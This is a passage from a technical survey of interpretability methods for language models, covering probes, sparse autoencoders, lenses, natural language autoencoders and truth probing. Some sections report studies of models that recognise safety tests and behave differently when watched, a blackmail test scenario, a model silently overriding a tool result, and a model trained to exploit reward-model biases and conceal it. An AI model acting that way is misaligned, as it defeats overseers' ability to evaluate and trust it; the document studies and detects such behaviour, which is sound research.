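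It is less clear whether language models work this way. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the same researchers found a direction in several language models that tracked how uncertain the next prediction was. Removing it from one layer of Pythia-410M did not specifically impair the model's Bayesian-like behaviour, so the model probably doesn't depend on that direction alone.

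### Transformers and state-space models compared

If state-space models trained on ordinary text develop the same representations as Transformers, those representations can't be due to attention specifically. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared Transformers with Mamba models, a type of state-space model, at sizes up to seven billion parameters. In the Transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation among activations, while in the Mamba models the variation was spread more evenly across directions. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, each attention layer increased the dominant direction's share of the variation, and the Mamba layers after it reduced that share again. This is good evidence that attention causes the difference.

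At a smaller scale, the models were much more alike. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten tokens with the most similar activations in each model, and the two lists overlapped heavily at corresponding depths. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions also decoded facts from LAMA with about equal accuracy, and the Transformers' dominant direction did not hold a disproportionate share of this information. However, the probes read the activation at the answer's last token. For "Dante was born in Florence", a probe would decode "Florence" from the activation at "Florence", which requires little knowledge of Dante.

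*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim with weaker evidence. It uses sparse autoencoders to describe the activations of a small Mamba model and a small Pythia model, and reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a Pythia feature. Two features counted as aligned if the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was, exceeded 0.35. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens pass this threshold if they share 52. The highest score for any pair was 0.41. Each Mamba feature could be matched with the best of 32,768 Pythia features, and the paper gives no baseline for chance, so the percentage is weak evidence that the two models share concepts.

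Attention and state-space models differ more clearly in how they find information. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied predictions that depend on an earlier item with a matching key. They proved that attention needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, while a broad class of state-space models needs a width that grows almost in proportion to that number. Going from 32 keys to 1,024 would double the width needed for attention and multiply the width needed for these state-space models by about 32, ignoring smaller factors.

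The proof lets the text affect how much the memory retains only in the first layer, a restriction Mamba doesn't have. But experiments with Mamba-2 showed a similar pattern. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a two-layer Transformer needed for a good score stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. Attention without the softmax did badly on this task, so the Transformer's advantage seems to come from the softmax's ability to put nearly all the weight on one item.

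Mamba-2 did better than the Transformer when the relevant item was always a fixed number of steps back. The smallest Transformer memory that gave a good score was 5.2 times the size of Mamba-2's. Transformers also tend to use past evidence more evenly, while Mamba-2 favours recent items. When Arda and colleagues changed the starting weights to favour the opposite pattern, most of the resulting performance gaps disappeared. So some differences between trained models reflect what each design learns most readily, even when both could learn the same thing.

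### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights are easy to display, but the words with the largest weights may not be the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that left the prediction the same.

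Different attention weights can produce the same output. If two tokens both have the value 5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A token with a large weight can also contribute less than a token with a small one. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including one that compares the learned weights with equal weights for every word and one that measures how much the weights vary between training runs. Another test freezes attention weights and reuses them in a diagnostic model. Alternative weights that had preserved the original model's predictions did poorly in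 the diagnostic model, so the learned weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments used recurrent networks, and the case for reading attention weights as explanations is weaker in a deep Transformer. After a few layers, the vector at "France" also contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word. For example, the induction head's weights correctly show that the model took information from "Oduya", but they don't show the earlier head that made this possible.

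*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon, but the two papers are compatible on the main point. Attention weights describe where a head takes its information from, and Wiegreffe and Pinter show that this can be informative. The weights do not by themselves explain the prediction, as Jain and Wallace argued, because the effect also depends on the values and the later layers. The evidence on the separate question of whether people find the weights helpful is also discouraging. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where the weights correlated with importance, and still found that using them as explanations failed to increase people's trust in the model.

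A researcher can use attention weights to guess which head matters, then test the guess by switching that head off, as in the experiments on induction heads. It also helps to compare the model with one whose attention weights are equal or random. In the review task, a model with random attention did slightly better than the standard one, so the standard model's weights would be a poor guide to why it classified a review as positive.

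## Describing activations without choosing a property in advance

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. Linear probes on the Othello model performed poorly when researchers labelled discs as black or white, but almost perfectly when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Researchers can try several labellings for a board game, but ordinary text involves a huge number of properties. When a language model does something strange, the relevant property may be one that nobody had considered.

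Several methods therefore start from the activation without any labels. Some break it into a sum of directions, and others describe it in words. These methods are useful for generating hypotheses, but it can be hard to tell whether a description came from the activation or from the tool that produced it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in an MLP layer are the obvious place to look for meaning, but they are often hard to interpret because many respond to things that seem unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. Far more than 1,000 concepts can be useful to a network with 1,000 neurons, so the network represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. With two neurons, (0.5, 0) might mean "dog"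 and (1, 0.5) might mean "apple". Concepts can sometimes be confused under this scheme. If (0.5, 0.5) stands for a third concept, then that concept and "dog" occurring together produce (1, 0.5), the pattern for "apple". The scheme works as long as such concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

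where f has many more entries than h. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching entry of f gives its strength. Researchers call such a direction a feature. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the sum of directions reproduces the activation. The second keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. (The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.)

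Suppose the directions include (1, 0) for French places, (0, 1) for ports and (0.6, 0.8) for Marseille. The activation (3, 4) is exactly 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and also 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single direction for Marseille. The feature for French places then has a strength of zero, even though Marseille is in France. Researchers call this feature absorption. Because of it, a strength of zero is poor evidence that the property is missing.

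In October 2023, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, reported many interpretable features from a one-layer Transformer. Later work found features in Claude. When researchers artificially increased the activation of one that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into its answers no matter how irrelevant it was, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mentions features more directly related to knowledge, which distinguish entities a model knows facts about from entities it doesn't, a property few researchers would have thought to label in advance.

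### Why a readable feature can mislead

Sparse autoencoders also produce readable features from Transformers with random weights, possibly because the text already has the kind of structure an autoencoder extracts and a random network largely preserves it. For example, every occurrence of the token "Marseille" starts from the same vector, whether or not the network is trained, so a feature for that token requires no learning. The usual scores, averaged over all of an autoencoder's features, often can't show whether it has found anything the network learned. Some features of trained models do clearly come from learned computation, but establishing this requires a comparison with an untrained network, as it does for probes.

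The features also depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting points among the main problems, along with features that never activate or that duplicate each other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that features often turned out vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. If two equally good autoencoders split the same activations differently, we can't treat either list of features as the model's own set of concepts. A particular feature may still be useful if an intervention confirms it, as happened with the maze models.

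When researchers already know which property they want, simpler methods have mostly done as well as sparse autoencoders or better. DeepMind's team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Results on making models forget information were similarly poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. Subtracting a single steering vector for this recognition raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%, and sparse autoencoders did no better than that vector.

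These results contributed to a change of aim at DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and began measuring its work by progress on specific tasks related to safety. The team also cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considered them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for. Critics replied that important discoveries often come from curiosity without a specific task in mind, and the team accepts that some researchers should keep working that way. Anthropic also kept working on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version from June that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

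### Whether most neurons already have one job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that much of this untangling was unnecessary. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the neuron for cats and cars famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

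Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. In an essay quoted at length on the blog thezvi, he gives the example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr".

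In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative directions of activity as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in 2023. With current AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

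With 500 neurons, sampling error would typically move the 70% by no more than about four points. The doubts are instead about what counts as one job. Neel Nanda of DeepMind thinks that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of his examples still have more than one meaning. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable. The tools have also changed, and anyone who searches long enough will find something in common between unrelated things, such as a cat and a car.

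The V-shape explanation is convincing mainly because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other images, including ones that should push it the other way. The labels for the language neurons need the same test. Someone who has read only the label should be able to predict whether a new text will activate the neuron. Running the whole audit on an untrained network would also help. If the AI tools found one main function for many of its random neurons, the 90% figure would reflect the tools more than Qwen. As of October, Cammarata's technical paper had not yet been published.

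Even if the figure is correct, it addresses only part of the problem. Nanda also objects that knowing part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing what the neurons do in combination. For example, a model's representation of where Marseille is could be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with a clear function of its own.

### The Jacobian lens

Nanda and colleagues applied the Othello model's final output matrix to activations from its earlier layers. This method is called the logit lens, and on a language model it turns a middle-layer activation into words. It assumes that all layers represent information in the same form. The words it produces from a language model's early layers are usually meaningless.

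Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, replaces the missing layers with an average of their effects. A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. To a first approximation the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

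J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh))

Here W_U is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model produce it, now or later in the text.

Averaging across prompts nearly removes effects that depend on one context. If a small step in some direction raises the score of "Norway" by 1 in all 1,000 prompts, the average effect is 1. If the step raises the score by 3 in one prompt and has no effect in the others, the average is 0.003.

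When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens gave words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it gave the next token instead. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results were mostly noise.

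The lens also assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, and the researchers use these directions to edit activations. They measure how much of two directions an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. If the directions for "France" and "Norway" were the first two axes, the swap would turn (5, 1, 3) into (1, 5, 3). Unlike patching, this method doesn't need a second text to copy activations from.

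### A small set of widely used representations

The researchers found that only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. They use the name "J-space" for the activations that a few of these directions can express. They propose that the J-space works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists describe in the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with, rather than to the processing that adjusts their posture.

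The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what a model says, so evidence that the model also uses them in other ways is more interesting. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently, take in its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. This is consistent with the earlier steering vector result, and it suggests that the model was using its recognition that it was being tested to choose its actions.

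The most direct support comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although they had not trained that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during those conversations, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. So the representations the model uses to describe its principles seem to be among those that guide its actions.

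The boundary of the J-space is uncertain. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its activations, so the lens directions may span the entire space, and any activation could then be a sum of enough of them. Whether an activation lies inside the J-space therefore depends on how many directions are allowed, a limit the researchers acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. The researchers don't claim that a Transformer shares the brain's architecture, since it processes each token in a single pass without the feedback loops the theory describes. They also take no position on subjective experience.

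### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words still leaves the reader to guess much of what an activation represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write whole paragraphs about an activation. The method has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and writes a description of the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and is trained to reconstruct the original activation from the description.

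Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's description of h and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions. The main score is the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for whole activations. The versions in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

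This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because of a preliminary training stage. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each of a set of text snippets. Both modules were then trained on these lists, paired with the real activations, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Some early runs without this stage produced garbled descriptions even as the reconstructions improved. But with this stage, the verbalizer begins by imitating guesses that another model made from the text alone.

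Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether the descriptions revealed information the activations could be expected to contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on five such tests improved over training, though one rose only from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. They note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five.

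### Case studies on Claude Opus 4.6

The most useful case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the user's message reached the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. Without these descriptions, probably no one would have trained a probe for the user's supposed native language. The malformed data also exist regardless of whether the verbalizer is reliable.

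In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features on the output, supported this account.

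The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally finished the couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one, and added the difference to the activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The steering result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with the intended effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a vector for "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had not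 planned "rabbit".

In a further experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Because the edit did not contain the desired answer, this is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur in the public version of the model.

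### Recognition of a test that the model did not mention

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that the situation might be artificial, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

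To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions did. Recognition appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Recognition also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

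The comparison with ordinary sessions is essential because the rule leaves many chances for error. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 39% of responses would count as showing recognition. At 0.1%, the figure would be 5%. The error rate appears low in the coding sessions, but with only 50 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. Errors may also be more common on text that looks like an exam.

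The main difficulty is that a description naming a benchmark may reflect the model's recognition of it, or the verbalizer may have recovered the question from the activation and recognised the benchmark itself. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because more realistic text would also make the benchmark harder for the verbalizer to recognise.

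The researchers also added or subtracted a vector for being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. The increase could mean only that the verbalizer read out what they had added. The decrease is more informative because the prompt still described the same artificial situation, so a verbalizer that relied entirely on reconstructing the prompt should have kept mentioning tests. However, the subtraction might also have removed some of the clues the verbalizer needed. The result makes it more likely that the descriptions reflect something in the model, though they can't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

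### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers can train a model to answer questions about an activation, which lets them ask about a property directly instead of waiting for a description to mention it. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA as an early method of this kind, and later versions are called activation oracles. The training data come from conversations where the answer is known. For example, an assistant might have a hidden instruction to discuss logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The model being trained, called the decoder, receives an activation from the conversation and the question "In what ways does the assistant engage the user?", and learns to mention the paradoxes in its answer.

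A decoder trained to answer questions about activations resembles a probe that accepts any question in ordinary language. It is convenient when a researcher already has a hypothesis, but training it requires activations whose contents are known, and these may differ considerably from the cases of interest. A question can also suggest its own answer. If asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, the decoder might answer yes because that sounds plausible, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

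Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such decoders starting from their verbalizer and found that small changes in a question's wording could shift scores by about 10% either way. When one decoder had to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names. Starting from the verbalizer gave better results than starting from the unmodified model, but a simpler preparation, training the decoder to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the preceding text, was often just as good. This suggests a decoder can pass many of these tests largely by recovering the text and answering from it.

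### Telling reading from guessing

A powerful probe might do the task itself, and this concern is much stronger when a large language model is used to describe activations. The model can reconstruct part of the input from the activation, draw a conclusion from it, and report that conclusion as though the activation had already encoded it. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are much less able to do this because they perform only simple operations on the activation.

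Descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about that text from the descriptions, and checked them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Overall, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

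True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting them also damaged the reconstruction more on average, although this was an unreliable way to judge individual claims. Both results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. A claim about the model's thinking could recur without being true. For example, if the verbalizer itself infers that Kyle's affair looks like a test, it may well infer the same at the next token.

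The simplest check is to give another model only the text and ask it to write the same kind of description. If that description also mentions a test, the original provides little evidence of what the activation contains beyond the text. Descriptions are more informative when they differ from the obvious reading of the text, as with the Russian answers to English questions.

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the model. An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would suit this well. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that first learned about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that the systems that score models' answers in training share 52 biases. It was then trained to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the underlying cause of this behavior. They could do so without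 access to the training data when they used natural language autoencoders, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The sparse autoencoders produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting biased scores.

The audit succeeded, because the agents found out what the model had learned. It is less clear what the individual activations contained. The verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and might have mentioned it when describing almost any recipe with chocolate. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5, with the same recipes, would show how often it mentions the study anyway.

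## Testing what a language model takes to be true

A probe can decode a city's location without showing that the model takes any sentence about the city to be true. To test for beliefs more directly, researchers run true and false sentences through a model and train a probe to tell their activations apart. Even a probe that succeeds on new sentences may have learned to detect something other than truth, because true and false sentences usually differ in other ways too.

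### What a truth probe may be picking up

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes in 2023 and reported high accuracy. Their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negated sentences. They report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would give, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes may have detected which words belong together and ignored the "not".

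Negations are easy to add, but other features are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need true sentences that nobody disputes, and these are usually also widely believed and easy to check online. Representing what people commonly say, whether or not it is true, helps a model predict text. A false sentence like "Marseille is in Norway" is also very unlikely text, so a probe may learn to recognise improbable sentences rather than false ones.

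A better test set varies these features separately. Suppose most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Sentence | True | Most people would agree | True if "not" is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | no | no | yes |
| Oslo is the capital of Sweden. | no | no | no |
| Oslo is not the capital of Sweden. | yes | yes | no |
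| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | yes | no | yes |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | no | yes | yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | no | yes | no |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | yes | no | no |

Three probes each get four of the eight sentences right: one for popular opinion, one that ignores "not", and one that labels every sentence without a "not" as true. If the test contained only the plain sentences about Paris and Oslo, the first two would look perfect.

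Researchers can separate the model's view from the view of a speaker in the text by presenting each sentence twice, once after a speaker agrees with it and once after a speaker denies it. A probe that detects the speaker's opinion would then get half of the cases right.

A probe trained only on ordinary facts could learn any of several features that fit them, and testing it on popular misconceptions shows which one it learned. Failing this test is evidence against the probe, but the model may still represent truth in a way the probe missed.

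The test should also include questions that the model consistently gets wrong. If a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should label that sentence as true. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding by Chi and colleagues that when models answered wrongly because they had retrieved incorrect knowledge, the activations were indistinguishable from those for correct answers. This makes such errors hard to detect from activations, but we would expect it if the activations reflect what the model takes to be true.

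### A method that needs no truth labels

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe, and there are no labels for questions people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with contrast-consistent search, a method that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

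1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Marseille in France?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No".
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

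Without the subtraction, the probe could give every text ending in "Yes" a probability of 1 and every text ending in "No" a probability of 0. Each pair of probabilities would add up to 1 but would depend only on the last word.

The probe's loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term favors confident probabilities, because without it the probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here, meaning yes.

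Swapping the two numbers, so that p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better result. (They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and".)

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time. Adjusting the cut-off so that each model gave both answers equally often raised this to 67.2%. The paper's method, which uses no labels, reached 71.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the method without labels missed much of what could be decoded from the models' activations.

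Another test placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This hardly affected most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe detected something that stayed accurate when the model's answers became worse, although this does not show that it was the model's belief.

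### Other features with the same loss

The method assumes that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can achieve zero loss. Let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

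For example, suppose a random half of the texts end in "Banana" and the rest in "Shed". A probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with "Banana", and the reverse for every question with "Shed". If "Is Oslo in France?" comes with "Banana", the probe gives a probability of 1 that Oslo is in France, and its loss is zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they are linear.

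Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran this experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, using the question of whether a film review was positive. When they added the random words, accuracy on that question fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that a probe could get this result without finding a representation of her beliefs, by checking whether the text contained either "positive" or "negative" twice or each word once.

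A third version made this shortcut harder to use by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts correctly except for those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in the random values they started training with.

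The researchers also found that the probes did better on common misconceptions when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a probe that detects knowledge. This result is weaker evidence than the other experiments, because the instruction could change how the model understands the question.

A simpler method, which ignores consistency, splits the activations along the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most. Its results mostly matched those of contrast-consistent search, so the consistency requirement may have contributed little to the original findings. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and the next most prominent difference may not reflect what the model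 knows.

These experiments refute the argument that consistency identifies knowledge, but they don't show that the models lacked the right answer, since a probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency requirements to have the same problem, because a model may also represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, and those beliefs can be consistent too. A probe that detects the views of an average scientist could pass every consistency test without detecting the model's own view, if it has one.

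### A model that always answers yes

Studies of newer models have examined how much of the information that probes find is missing from the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest did not because of one change in meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped names. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

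A linear probe on a middle layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers always tested the probe on logical structures that were not in its training data. The probe still reached 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used nearly the same words as the valid one. A baseline that measured word overlap reached only 0.76 on the main set.

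Most of this information was also in the model's output scores. The score of "yes" minus the score of "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any training. Suppose this difference is 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions, and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. All four are above zero, so the model always answers yes, but a cut-off of 4.5 would get every case right. For the real model, a single adjusted cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.980 for the output scores and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added very little.

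Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations. If the output scores rank the answers well but the answers are poor, the cut-off is in the wrong place. If only the probe ranks them well, the information doesn't reach the output. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer. They found the third situation in a task about an ant moving on a grid, where the wrong positions were correct positions from other examples and so contained no clue that they were wrong. On long paths, the AUC was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe.

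The paper counts a model as knowing something if a linear probe can decode it from the model's internal representations, which is a much weaker condition than belief. The task also tests whether a model can check an argument in the prompt, so it reveals little about facts stored in the model's parameters.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer as right or wrong.

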